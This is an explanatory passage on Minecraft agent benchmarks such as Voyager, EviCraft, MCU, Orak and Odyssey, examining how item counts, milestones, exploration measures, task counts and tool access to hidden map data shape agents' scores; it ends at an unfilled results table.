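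Hafner deliberately gave Crafter some achievements that depend on each other, to test depth, and some that are independent, to test breadth, so its score measures both. Some of the independent achievements have little to do with skill. An agent choosing actions at random woke up safely after sleeping in 94 percent of games, compared with 73 percent for the human experts. Rainbow, a learning method, planted a sapling in 94 percent of its games but never made an iron pickaxe. The experts planted a sapling in 24 percent of theirs and made the pickaxe in 26 percent.

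Language models now play Crafter as part of BALROG, a collection of games for testing them. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, their Crafter score is the percentage of milestones achieved, averaged over runs. Collecting a rare diamond therefore counts no more than any other milestone.

### When breadth and depth disagree

Readers can use the item lists in the Voyager paper to score the same trials for both breadth and depth. Under EviCraft's rule, Voyager's three trials would earn 130, 130 and 150 points, because every list includes an iron pickaxe but only the third includes a diamond. AutoGPT's trials would earn 30, 130 and 130, because the first got no further than a crafting table. Voyager would average 137 points and AutoGPT 97.

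Voyager therefore leads AutoGPT by about 1.4 to 1 in points, 3.2 to 1 in item types and 15.3 to 1 in time to a wooden tool. The points ratio means little by itself because the scale is arbitrary, but Voyager's first trial also shows that a high item count does not guarantee depth in the tech tree. The trial produced 63 item types and no diamond, although the route to a diamond needs only twelve.

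EviCraft shows the same separation with many more runs. The three mid-sized models, which were too close to rank on Survival, differed by up to about 50 item types on Discovery. For each pair, Yi and colleagues attribute 94 to 98 percent of the difference to items made from surface materials, which need no progress beyond the early tiers.

The two tasks used the same tools and starting worlds but different instructions, and the instructions had a large effect. DeepSeek reached the diamond in 32 percent of its one-hour Survival runs, where it was told to advance as far as possible. It held a diamond in only 2 percent of its two-hour Discovery runs, where it was told to obtain as many item types as possible. GLM's rate fell much less, from 32 to 20 percent.

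DeepSeek's 2 percent on Discovery is therefore weak evidence of whether it can find diamonds. Voyager's two trials without a diamond call for the same caution. Its curriculum aimed for diverse discoveries, and not getting a diamond while pursuing variety is weaker evidence of inability than failing at a task to get one.

### Depth as a check on collecting

Scoring by milestones removes the direct reward for collecting irrelevant items. Under EviCraft's Survival rule, a hundred kinds of slab and dye add no points. If the score includes time, an agent that stops to make them will usually score lower.

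But a depth score does not measure surplus either. Two agents that reach the diamond at the same moment get the same score even if one is carrying five hundred blocks of cobblestone it will never use. An agent that collects more than it needs loses points only when the collecting slows it down or gets it killed.

A list of milestones also favours one way of playing. EviCraft's sequence goes from the diamond pickaxe to obsidian to a portal frame, but players can also form the frame in place by pouring water over lava, without any diamonds. Since only the furthest milestone counts, an agent that did this would get full credit once the frame was complete. If each step earned points instead, it would score lower than an agent that took the usual route. Under either rule, armour and food supplies earn nothing, even when they kept the agent alive long enough to find a diamond.

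Another weakness is that most milestones only require the agent to have an item. In EviCraft, this is true of 16 of the 22 milestones, including the first 13. Few runs in the perception-limited condition got past those 13, since no model reached the thirteenth, obsidian, in more than 12 percent of runs.

Scoring possession rather than use is less of a problem in the middle of the chain. An agent normally needs a stone pickaxe to get iron ore and an iron pickaxe to get a diamond, so having the later item is good evidence that it used the earlier tool. The exceptions are items from chests or trades, and the last tool in the chain. An agent that makes a diamond pickaxe and never uses it gets the same 170 points as one that mines with it. Swords have this problem at every tier, because no later tool requires them.

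VAB-Minecraft, a set of tasks that *EvolvingBrain* (2026) uses to test its agent, has the same problem as EviCraft. An agent succeeds by having the required item in the required quantity, and it gets partial credit for intermediate items. Requiring a quantity makes the goal more exact, but the goal is still to possess items.

Milestones can test for more than the items an agent holds. The evaluation program in *MineExplorer* (2026) can check the player's inventory, position and equipment, as well as the blocks and creatures in chosen areas. A milestone can therefore require an agent to wear a helmet, stand in a certain place or put a block somewhere. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) measures verified progress through a graph of connected tasks separately from the item or tool milestones that the agent reaches along the way. This shows when an agent has acquired tools without completing the stages of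 a task.

### Tasks grouped by tier

Recent papers still organise their results by tier, even when agents attempt separate tasks instead of one long progression. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that turns its successes and failures into written advice for later attempts. Its 70 test tasks, most of which start from an empty inventory, are divided into seven groups named after materials or equipment. They include making tools, but also trading with villagers, repairing equipment and building circuits from redstone, a mineral that carries power in the game.

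The table shows success rates when GPT-5.5 plans the agent's steps. For comparison, it includes the older planning agent from *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, which the paper tested on the same tasks. The labels "easy" and "hard" come from the paper.

| Group | Tasks | Label | Older planning agent | MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 11 | Easy | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| Stone | 10 | Easy | 72.4% | 94.8% |
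| Gold | 7 | Easy | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| Iron | 16 | Hard | 20.3% | 60.1% |
| Redstone | 6 | Hard | 11.8% | 36.5% |
| Armour | 13 | Hard | 6.1% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 7 | Hard | 3.7% | 18.9% |

Results by group are more informative than the overall success rates of 31.7 and 54.9 percent. MineEvolve improved on the older agent by about 13 percentage points on wooden tasks and 40 on iron tasks. Almost all of its remaining room for improvement is beyond the stone tier. The wooden group no longer distinguishes the best agents, since the agent from *Optimus-2* also succeeded 99.2 percent of the time.

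The gold group shows that tier labels can be misleading. The paper classes gold tasks as easy because it treats them as lower-tier objectives, but a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine gold ore. Every system in the comparison did worse on gold than on iron, and gold was MineEvolve's worst group with four of the five language models tested as planners. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, moving gold to the hard tasks would raise MineEvolve's easy average from 77.0 to 97.1 percent and lower its hard average from 40.2 to 36.9 percent.

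## Distance travelled and map area explored

Unlike item counts and most milestones, which depend on what an agent has held, Voyager's third measure depends on where the agent has been. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the other methods, and they present this result as map coverage. But distance is not the same as coverage, since an agent can walk a long way and see little of the surrounding area, or search a small area thoroughly without going far.

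### Voyager's map

Wang and colleagues recorded an agent's position each time it queried GPT-4 and plotted the positions on an overhead map. On the map in the main text, they drew the smallest circle enclosing each trajectory. The paper doesn't give distances in blocks or a formula for the ratio of 2.3, so the ratio could compare the lengths of the trajectories or the widths of the circles. If it compares widths, the areas differ by a factor of 5.3 (2.3 squared), and Voyager's lead looks larger on the map than it does in the reported ratio.

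The recorded positions leave out any movement between queries. Voyager's programs can call a routine that walks in one direction for up to a minute, or until it finds what the program needs. If a program sends the agent out and back between two queries, the trip does not appear in the recorded trajectory.

Voyager's instructions also encouraged travel. The curriculum prompt includes the sentence "I don't want to stay in one place" and forbids building a shelter, even at night. The code-writing prompt tells the model to explore often, in a random direction each time, before mining or hunting. The other methods had only a general instruction to explore and collect items. Some of Voyager's extra distance may therefore come from its instructions rather than a greater ability to get around.

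The paper's appendix lists the types of terrain each agent crossed:

| Method | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Meadow, desert, river, savanna, forest, plains, bamboo jungle, dripstone caves | Snowy plains, frozen river, dripstone caves, snowy taiga, beach | Plains, sunflower plains, meadow, forest, flower forest, old-growth birch forest, snowy slopes, frozen peaks, river, ocean, beach, stony shore |
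| ReAct | Plains, desert, jungle | Snowy plains, snowy taiga, snowy slopes | Dark forest, dripstone caves, grove, jagged peaks |
| Reflexion | Plains, flower forest | Snowy taiga | Old-growth birch forest, river, ocean, beach, plains |
| AutoGPT | Plains, dripstone caves, savanna, meadow | Snowy taiga | Plains, stony shore, forest, ocean |

Voyager crossed the most biomes in every trial, averaging 8.3, compared with 3.3 for ReAct, 3.0 for AutoGPT and 2.7 for Reflexion. The total depends on how the game names biomes, since plains and sunflower plains count separately, just as different kinds of wood count as separate items.

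Among the other three methods, variety of terrain is a weak measure of skill. ReAct crossed slightly more types of terrain than AutoGPT but collected far fewer items. In its third trial, ReAct passed through four types and picked up only dirt and pointed dripstone. AutoGPT made an iron pickaxe in its second trial, which it spent entirely in snowy taiga, a cold conifer forest.

### A straight walk and a local search

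To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose three agents each walk 990 blocks on flat ground, on a map divided into cells of 10 by 10 blocks. The first walks in a straight line. The second searches a square of 100 by 100 blocks, going back and forth in ten rows that are 10 blocks apart. The third paces between the centres of two neighbouring cells. All three start in the same corner of the square, and the first agent follows the square's edge before leaving it.

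| Measure | Straight walk | Local search | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 990 blocks | 990 blocks | 990 blocks |
| Diameter of the smallest enclosing circle | 990 blocks | 127 blocks | 10 blocks |
| Cells visited anywhere on the map | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Share of the square's 100 cells visited | 10% | 100% | 2% |

The pacing agent scores as well on path length as the other two. The straight walk scores by far the highest on the enclosing circle, with a diameter almost eight times that of the local search and an area about 60 times as large. That circle includes a huge area that the agent never went near.

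The straight walk and the local search visit the same number of cells here only because the cells are as wide as the gaps between the rows. If the cells were 50 blocks wide, the straight walk would visit 20 and the local search 4. The local search scores higher when the measure is the share of a fixed area explored, but a researcher first has to decide which area matters.

Recording positions only occasionally also favours straight travel. Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive recorded positions:

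L = Σ |pₖ₊₁ − pₖ|

Suppose the researcher records a position every 200 blocks of travel and at the end. The straight walk still measures 990 blocks. The local search is back on the same side of the square each time, so its recorded path is only 90 blocks long. Voyager's trajectories could also understate distance in this way, because they include only the positions where the agent queried the model.

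A top-down map also does not record depth. An agent that digs straight down for 60 blocks stays in one cell, although digging down is usually a better way to find diamonds than walking across the surface.

### When a longer path means a harder search

EviCraft shows that agents can travel farther because they are having more trouble. In its diamond stage, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash starts in a cave with an iron pickaxe, food, torches and other supplies, and has 15 minutes of game time to make a diamond pickaxe. Yi and colleagues ran this stage 30 times in each of two conditions, from the same point in the same world. They measured travel as the sum of the three-dimensional distances between recorded positions, so digging downwards counts.

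| Result | Agent and tools limited to what the agent had seen | Tools with hidden ore locations |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 163 blocks | 66 blocks |
| Middle half of attempts | 111 to 263 blocks | 51 to 86 blocks |
| Successful attempts | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Without the hidden locations, the agent typically travelled about two and a half times as far and succeeded about a third as often. In one such attempt, it covered roughly 466 blocks over the full 15 minutes and found no diamond. In an attempt with the hidden locations, it mined three nearby deposits and finished the pickaxe in about 64 seconds, travelling about 35 blocks.

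The stopping rule probably adds to the difference. An attempt ends when the agent gets the pickaxe, while an agent that finds nothing can keep travelling until time runs out, which happened in 18 of the 19 failures. Distance in this test is therefore partly a result of failure.

The task was possible without the hidden locations. Yi and colleagues had 30 human volunteers try it once each, with the same tools and knowledge of the world as the limited agent, and 22 succeeded. Better searching could therefore have raised the agent's success rate, but the distance it travelled does not show how well it searched.

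### Coverage and revisits

Later Minecraft work has measured exploration more directly. In *MrSteve*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2024) gave agents 6,000 steps, or five minutes of game time, to explore a 100-by-100-block map with mountains and a river. They divided the map into an 11-by-11 grid and calculated the percentage of cells each agent entered. They also measured how often each agent returned to the same cells, with fewer returns being better.

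Park and colleagues' agent, MrSteve, builds on Steve-1, which follows short written instructions using the picture on the screen but remembers only the last few seconds. MrSteve adds a memory of places and events, and explores by heading for the least-visited part of the map. Park and colleagues compared it with Steve-1 and with Plan4MC, an earlier agent. They also tried different versions of the part that chooses a destination and the part that walks there.

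| Destination chosen by | Movement controlled by | Map coverage | Revisit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrSteve | MrSteve | 84.4% | 0.38 |
| MrSteve | Plan4MC | 31.8% | 4.47 |
| Plan4MC | MrSteve | 29.8% | 4.72 |
| Plan4MC | Plan4MC | 16.4% | 6.20 |
| Steve-1, with the instruction "Go Explore" | Steve-1 | 50.8% | 2.68 |

Replacing either part of MrSteve cut its coverage by more than half. Low coverage can therefore mean that an agent chooses destinations badly or that it cannot cross a river, and the percentage alone does not show which. Steve-1 tended to walk straight until it hit a wall and then follow the wall. On an open map, this habit could have produced a long path and a very large enclosing circle.

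The revisit count includes only cells with more than 300 recorded visits, because an agent needs some time to leave a cell. If each step in a cell counts as a visit, 300 visits take 15 seconds, and at most 19 of the 121 cells can pass that threshold in one run. The measure would then mostly detect agents that stay in a cell or keep returning to it, and would miss brief returns.

*PokeRL* (2026), which trains agents to play Pokémon Red, uses a simpler ratio, total steps divided by the number of different positions visited. Giving the agent a record of its past positions lowered this ratio from 4.8 to 3.1 and raised its coverage of the starting town from 12 to 41 percent.

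MrSteve has an advantage on the coverage test because its rule for choosing destinations closely matches the measure. Such a match doesn't guarantee a high score, since Plan4MC's destination policy was trained to visit as many different cells as possible and still did much worse.

Park and colleagues also tested whether exploration helped with other tasks. An agent had to obtain something scarce, such as wool, then something common, such as dirt, and then the scarce resource again. MrSteve found the scarce resource much faster the second time because it could return to a place it remembered. Steve-1 took about as long as before, or longer. A version of MrSteve that explored with Plan4MC's method did worse than the full agent because it had trouble finding the scarce resource at all.

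Coverage percentages from different papers are hard to compare. *WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) counts a cell as covered if the agent has visited or seen it. Its agent covered 97 percent of a 128-by-128-block map in 10,000 steps, compared with 67 percent for MrSteve and 19 percent for Steve-1. In Park and colleagues' test, Steve-1 covered 51 percent, even though it had fewer steps and only visited cells counted. The larger map and different grid in *WISE* may explain much of Steve-1's lower score there.

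An agent's measured map coverage can depend more on what it sees than on where it walks. In a simplified simulation, Cheng and Chen's agent covered 98 percent of a 384-by-384-block map in 20,000 steps of one block each. A path that long can touch at most about 14 percent of the blocks, so most of the coverage must come from counting blocks the agent saw or from using cells larger than one block.

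### When coverage is useful

Coverage is a good measure when the task is to make a map or find something in an unknown place. If a target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area, the chance that an agent has found it equals the share of the area the agent has covered. By that reasoning, MrSteve would have an 84 percent chance of reaching the target's cell, and Steve-1 would have 51 percent.

The calculation fails when some places are much more likely than others to contain the item. Diamonds are deep underground, and Park and colleagues tested exploration only on the surface, so even full coverage in their test would be little evidence that an agent could find diamonds. A competent agent looking for diamonds would leave most of the surface unexplored.

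*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a measure that gives credit for useful discoveries instead of area. A researcher lists M checkpoints, such as important objects, places the agent can reach or things it can use. The score is the share of these that the agent finds:

ECC = (1/M) Σ 1[cᵢ found]

The term in brackets equals 1 if the agent has found checkpoint cᵢ and 0 otherwise. In Minecraft, the list might include the nearest water, a cave entrance and a village. Crossing a thousand blocks of empty desert would then add nothing. However, someone has to choose the checkpoints, and an agent gets no credit for a useful discovery that is not on the list.

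Navigation researchers usually try to minimise distance travelled. *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (2026) compares robots by how much of a building or other space they map per metre travelled. In one comparison, a robot using a greedy method travelled 517 metres, nearly 100 metres farther than one using the paper's own method, but mapped only 90 percent of the area.

For trips to a known destination, Park and colleagues use success weighted by path length, or SPL:

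SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trips, Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the shortest distance to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent actually travels. A successful trip that covers twice the shortest distance scores 0.5. One version of MrSteve's navigator reached its goal in 98 percent of trips on flat ground and 100 percent in mountains. Its SPL was 0.90 on flat ground but only 0.15 in mountains, where it took long detours that the success rate does not measure.

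Good planning can also reduce the distance an agent needs to travel. Cheng and Chen's agent can reorder its tasks when it sees an opportunity. If it needs both wood and beef and passes a cow on the way to a tree, it can kill the cow immediately instead of coming back later. It would then score lower on Voyager's distance measure because it travelled less.

### Exploring more than a task needs

Unlike acquisition, exploration leaves no items to count. A researcher can find 500 unnecessarily mined blocks of cobblestone in an agent's inventory or a chest. An agent that walks 500 unnecessary blocks uses up time and food and may run into danger, but leaves only its path to measure.

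Exploration can help an agent later if the agent records what it has seen. MrSteve records where it saw a cow, so it can go back when it needs meat. Voyager's prompts list some recently seen blocks and any chests the agent has found, but they include no map of the places it has visited. Much of what Voyager passed was of little use later unless it collected something there.

An agent can also keep exploring after it has learned enough, so higher coverage is not always better. Once it has found the one diamond it needs, covering the rest of the map does not help with that task. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) illustrates this with a test in which agents see only part of a handwritten digit at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 58 percent of the digit's strokes in an average of 3.5 moves when it had a record of its past views, and 72 percent in 6.2 moves when it had a grid map instead. If the task is just to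 name the digit, the extra moves help only when the agent could not already recognise it.

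## Number of tasks solved

Researchers also score agents by how many tasks they complete. A task can be anything that someone can describe and check, so this measure can cover abilities that add nothing to the inventory, such as killing a skeleton or sleeping in a bed. But many published tasks mainly require the agent to obtain an item. The score also depends on whether the agent or the researchers chose the tasks.

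### Tasks an agent sets itself

Voyager's curriculum sets one short task at a time, following a pattern such as "Craft [quantity] [item]" or "Kill [quantity] [mob]". These tasks have no natural size, so the count depends on how the curriculum divides the work. If it sets an iron pickaxe as the task, an agent that makes one has completed one task. If it sets the log, the planks, the sticks and every other step separately, the same agent has completed eleven. Quantities also affect the count. One of Voyager's stored programs catches five fish, which could have been five tasks of one fish each.

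The count also depends on how easy the tasks are. An agent that only gave itself the task of digging up dirt would almost never fail. Wang and colleagues instruct the curriculum to avoid tasks that are too hard for the agent's current skills and resources. They also rule out building, placing, planting and trading, because the agent's written state does not show whether these have succeeded. Both rules make sense for an agent that is still learning, but with them a high success rate partly reflects a good choice of tasks.

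Some failures also have little to do with skill. Voyager's curriculum occasionally proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in its version of the game. Self-verification sometimes failed to accept a spider's string as evidence that the agent had killed the spider. Its results also affect what the agent attempts next.

None of Wang and colleagues' four evaluations counts the tasks that Voyager set itself. For the fourth, they chose the tasks.

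### Voyager's test on unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it one of four targets: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. GPT-4 split the target into subgoals. Each method had three attempts at each target, with up to 50 prompting iterations per attempt. The table shows the number of successes, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

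| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) | 4 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 12 |

ReAct and Reflexion also failed every attempt.

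This tests transfer, because the agent could bring the programs it had written in earlier worlds but not its items or knowledge of the map. Voyager succeeded 12 times with those programs and 11 times without them, so they made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. They did make it faster, cutting the average from between 26 and 36 iterations to between 18 and 21. If the limit had been 25 iterations instead of 50, much of that difference in speed would probably have shown up as a difference in tasks solved.

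The limit also helps explain why AutoGPT solved none of the tasks. All four targets normally require iron, and AutoGPT took well over 50 iterations on average to get an iron tool while exploring. Its twelve failures may therefore all reflect the same weakness, slow progress to iron.

The results also help explain Voyager's poor record with diamonds. The version without a skill library never made a diamond tool while exploring. When its target was a diamond pickaxe, it succeeded in two of three attempts, with less than a third as many iterations. The sample is small, but it suggests that the exploring agent missed diamonds partly because it was working on other tasks.

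All four targets are items, so a program could check every result from the inventory. But unlike the item count, this test gives no credit for anything the agent picks up along the way.

### From MineDojo to MCU

The researchers who write a fixed suite decide how large and how difficult its tasks are. Linxi Fan and colleagues released an early large suite, MineDojo, in 2022, and Voyager runs on its software. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,560 creative tasks in MineDojo, each defined by a written instruction, and reports that many repeat each other. For example, two of the tasks are to build a Nether portal, so an agent with that one skill could solve both.

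Other MineDojo tasks have no clear end, such as designing a transport system for a city. Zheng and colleagues describe many of the creative tasks as impossible even for humans. However, players have built one of their examples, a working redstone calculator. Still, a task that takes an expert days is of little use for comparing agents that struggle to make a bucket.

Zheng and colleagues' own suite, Minecraft Universe (MCU), contains 3,452 "atomic" tasks, each defined by a single goal. They took some from earlier suites, leaving out duplicates and tasks that were too hard, and others from the Minecraft Wiki and brainstorming with players and language models. They generated the rest from the game's data, which let them add, for example, a task for each thing a player can craft, mine, eat or break.

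With this method, the number of tasks depends on the number of item names. Examples from the suite involve a yellow banner, yellow dye and smooth red sandstone stairs, so the suite probably has the same problem with variants as the item count.

An atomic task in MCU usually covers only the last step towards an item. For each task, GPT-4o writes commands that set up the starting conditions. For crafting tasks, it provides more material than the recipe needs, because language models make mistakes with quantities. For mining diamonds, it supplies an iron pickaxe and puts the ore nearby, so the task is much shorter than the same goal in Voyager's test, where the agent began with nothing.

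The starting position can change the result even when the goal stays the same. GROOT, an agent that imitates a video of the task, averaged 0.85 out of 1 for progress towards sleeping in a bed when it started on an open plain with the bed in front of it. When the agent and the bed were inside a house, its average fell to 0.50, and it sometimes clicked on a chest or walked out of the door.

MCU can also combine atomic tasks with "and" and "or" to create an unlimited number of new tasks. A longer combination is not always harder. For example, an agent can get full credit for "craft a wooden sword or find a diamond" by crafting only the sword.

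### MCU's automatic judge

Many MCU tasks, such as decorating a cave, have no result that a simple program can check. Zheng and colleagues therefore give GPT-4o every 30th frame from a video of the attempt, and it scores six aspects: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity.

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent agreement between GPT-4o, the judge, and human ratings. Expert players watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose the better one on each of six aspects. The researchers kept the 236 pairs in which the players had picked a winner and tested whether GPT-4o picked the same one. This measures agreement on which video is better, not how often GPT-4o correctly recognises that a task was solved. The 91.5 is the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, over the six aspects. For progress, the aspect closest to whether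 the agent solved the task, the score is 84.

Leaving out ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad probably made the test easier. When GPT-4o rated single videos instead, its progress scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, close to the 0.83 between human raters.

The judge's F1 score is 100 for survival and exploration but only 73 for mining and 62 for crafting, which need a judge least. MCU's environment already records the inventory, so a program could check directly whether the agent has made a ladder. For item tasks, that check would be more accurate and take less compute than using a language model to judge a video.

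Zheng and colleagues tested only agents that play with a mouse and keyboard, so the scores are not comparable with Voyager's. On a standard set of 100 tasks, the best agent, Steve-1, averaged 31 percent progress in the easier setting and 23 percent in the harder one.

### Orak's eight targets

*ORAK* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 12 video games. In the Minecraft part, the model writes code for Mineflayer and must obtain one of eight targets: a crafting table, a stone pickaxe, a furnace, a bucket, a golden sword, a diamond pickaxe, an enchanting table or a Nether portal. It starts with an empty inventory and has up to 100 steps. An attempt scores 100 if the target appears in the inventory at any step, and 0 otherwise.

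| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 each |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 |
| Human novices | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.7 |
| Eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters | 0.0 each |

These results are from 2025, and agents have since completed the whole game, but the results still show how a short list of tasks can fail to distinguish between models. The top three models all made the same six items and failed at the enchanting table and the portal. Models with different weaknesses also got the same score of zero. Five of the six smallest models never wrote a program that would run, while the sixth could sometimes move around and mine wood but could not make a crafting table.

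The portal is a puzzling target because it is a structure and never appears in an inventory. If Park and colleagues used only the inventory check they describe, the highest possible score was 87.5.

The eight targets also overlap. An agent needs a crafting table to make a stone pickaxe, and it normally needs a diamond pickaxe to mine the obsidian for an enchanting table. The number of targets an agent can reach therefore roughly measures how far it can get in the tech tree. Every attempt begins at the same point in the same world, so a convenient cave or a nearby forest would help in all of them.

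### Odyssey's criticism and its alternative

In the 2025 version of *Odyssey*, Liu and colleagues argue that tests built around the tech tree, where an agent collects materials and crafts tools in an order set by their dependencies, only measure whether a language model can put crafting steps in the right sequence. Such tasks have few possible solutions, so they show little about how the model handles problems with many.

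Their own agent partly supports this argument. It has a library of 223 ready-made routines, and the one for mining a diamond checks for an iron pickaxe. If the agent has none, the routine calls another one to craft it, which checks its own requirements in turn. Because the code sets the order of steps, a language model has little planning left to do in such a task. The routines obtained a diamond within 15 minutes in all 120 test runs, taking 6.5 minutes on average.

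But getting a diamond requires finding the ore as well as putting the steps in order. In EviCraft's diamond stage, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash already had an iron pickaxe, but it failed most of its attempts unless its tools supplied the ore's location. Liu and colleagues' criticism therefore fits best when an agent's tools locate the ore.

Liu and colleagues propose three other kinds of task. The first is long-term planning, mostly in combat. The agent learns which monsters it will face, decides which swords and armour to craft, gathers the materials and then fights. They measure its success rate, its remaining health and the time it takes. Better equipment gives more protection but takes longer to make, and the planner's instructions include the warning that "more is not always better". Items are useful here only if they help win the fight, so making an unnecessary helmet wastes time.

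An eight-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on material from the Minecraft Wiki beat a single zombie in all eight attempts, but beat three zombies in only one of eight. Against a skeleton, it won all eight fights with an average of 13.6 out of 20 health points left, while the original model won four of eight with 17.6 left. These averages cover only successful fights, so the original model may look healthier only because its worst fights are left out.

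The second kind of task tests how the agent adapts its plans to what is nearby. It consists of eight farming jobs, such as milking a cow or making sugar. Liu and colleagues record success and time over five attempts at each job. GPT-4o succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts, and the larger of the two models they trained succeeded in 31.

The third kind is free exploration, which again uses the item count as its measure. The instructions closely follow Voyager's, except that the planner must not specify the type of wood. This change is useful because it gives the agent less reason to collect oak and birch separately.

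### How many tasks are about obtaining an item

The published lists allow a rough count of the tasks that an agent completes by obtaining a particular item.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks to obtain an item | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager's unseen tasks | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Orak's Minecraft targets | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Odyssey's farming tasks | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| MCU's main experiment | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| Odyssey's long-term planning tasks | 13 | 1 | 8% |

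Tilling soil with a hoe is the only farming task in Odyssey that doesn't end with a new item. The other tasks require the agent to deal with animals or crops, but they still produce an item, such as wool from shearing a sheep or a bucket of milk from milking a cow.

Of the twelve MCU tasks, five are for crafting, five are for mining, and in two the agent makes a crafting table or mines a diamond from scratch. The twelve leave out a task to dye and shear a sheep because only the shearing produces an item. The share of about a third reflects Zheng and colleagues' choice of five atomic tasks from each of six categories. It could well be higher in the full list of 3,452 tasks, because they could generate many tasks from item names.

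### Advantages of item tasks

Tasks to obtain an item, like the item count, can be scored without a judge. Different agents can also attempt the same task, which is impossible when each agent sets its own. The comparison is fair only if the agents start in the same conditions, because obtaining a diamond takes very different amounts of work in MCU and in Voyager's test.

Another advantage is that each task has a natural stopping point. An agent that has to make a compass is finished when it has one, and any other items it collects don't count toward the task.

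A simple success count does not show whether an agent took more than it needed. Odyssey instructs its critic, the model that checks the agent's work, to count exceeding the requirements as success, so an agent that needs one log and mines forty passes. This rule is sensible for deciding whether the agent can get a log.

### When a task count is an item count

Suppose a suite consists of n tasks, each to obtain a different item type xᵢ, and an agent can work on all of them in a single run. If X is the set of target items and H is the set of item types the agent has held during the run, the number of tasks solved is

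N = Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ H] = |H ∩ X|

Both expressions give the number of target items that the agent has held. This is the unique-item count restricted to a chosen list, so the two scores are identical if the list includes every item in the game.

The result is different if the agent attempts each task separately, starting with an empty inventory. It may obtain twelve item types on the way to a diamond, but it solves only one task and has to gather wood again for the next. Collecting flowers on the way does not add to its score. The total over all attempts still measures how many items the agent can obtain, as with Zhu and colleagues' 262 item tasks, but within each attempt the score rewards going straight to the target.

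A task count measures something different from an item count when an agent can hold the right items and still fail. In Odyssey's combat tasks, an agent can have a diamond sword and still lose the fight. An agent can also have a bed without having slept in it, or a hoe without having tilled a field. Holding the right items is also not enough for building tasks, or for milestones such as MineExplorer's that depend on where the agent stands or what it has placed.

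## What tools and game rules contribute to a score

An agent's score depends on its tools and the game's settings as well as its language model. Item counts, milestones, distances and task counts measure only the combined effect of all three.

### One call to mine diamond ore

Voyager's model can mine a diamond with a single instruction, `mineBlock(bot, "diamond_ore", 1)`. In the code that Wang and colleagues published, this helper calls Mineflayer's search function to find diamond ore within 32 blocks of the player. It then passes the result to a second routine, which takes the player to the ore and collects it.

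Mineflayer's search can find ore behind twenty blocks of solid rock, in a place the agent has never been. A Minecraft server sends each player's program whole columns of the map, from the bottom of the world to the top. On a person's computer, the game uses this data to draw the visible surfaces. Mineflayer searches the data directly, and Yi and colleagues found no line-of-sight test in its code.

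The documentation for PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* lists "Milliseconds to find any block" among the library's features. A person would have to dig many tunnels to check even a small part of the about 137,000 blocks in a sphere with a radius of 32 blocks. The feature is useful for making a bot fetch things, but it removes most of the difficulty from a test of searching.

If no ore is in range, Voyager's model can call its exploring routine, which can repeat the search every second as the player walks. Voyager still has to explore, but only until the player is within 32 blocks of hidden ore.

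Wang and colleagues instruct the model to always use the 32-block range, adding "Do not cheat". This rule limits how far the search reaches but still lets it go through rock. Smyth and Suglia kept the mining helper and the range when they ran Voyager with GPT-4o in 2025. The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon in 2026 had no ready-made mining helper, but Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Mineflayer still gave the agents access to the blocks behind solid rock and to the dragon's internal state, which they inspected between fights.

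### Three ways for hidden facts to reach an agent

Yi and colleagues designed EviCraft to measure how much an agent benefits from map data beyond what it has seen. It compares two conditions that differ only in the information available to the agent and its tools. In the perception-limited condition, they can use only what the agent has recently seen or revealed. In the loaded-map condition, they can use every block and creature in the map columns that the server is currently sending, which extend at least 64 blocks horizontally in each direction.

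Hidden facts can enter in three places:

- The prompt. Voyager's description of its surroundings names the types of block within 32 blocks, including those out of sight.
- A query. The model's program can request information, such as the position of the nearest iron ore.
- A tool. A routine such as `mineBlock` reads the map while it runs, even if the model never receives the ore's position.

Limiting what the model receives in its prompt does not stop its tools from using the game's own data. Yi and colleagues read the released code of three other Minecraft systems with such limits, MP5, ADAM and MineLand, and found that the tools in all three still use that data to choose their targets. Agents that play from the screen with a mouse and keyboard have no such tools.

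Yi and colleagues tested whether EviCraft enforces its perception limit by putting a player in a closed stone room with diamond ore behind one wall. In the perception-limited condition, a search found nothing and the collecting tool did not mine the ore. In the loaded-map condition, the same script mined it. When the player had seen the ore beforehand, the tool mined it in both conditions.

### What the loaded map adds

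The table gives average results for the two main tasks, Survival and Discovery.

| Model | Survival points, perception-limited | Survival points, loaded map | Item types, perception-limited | Item types, loaded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
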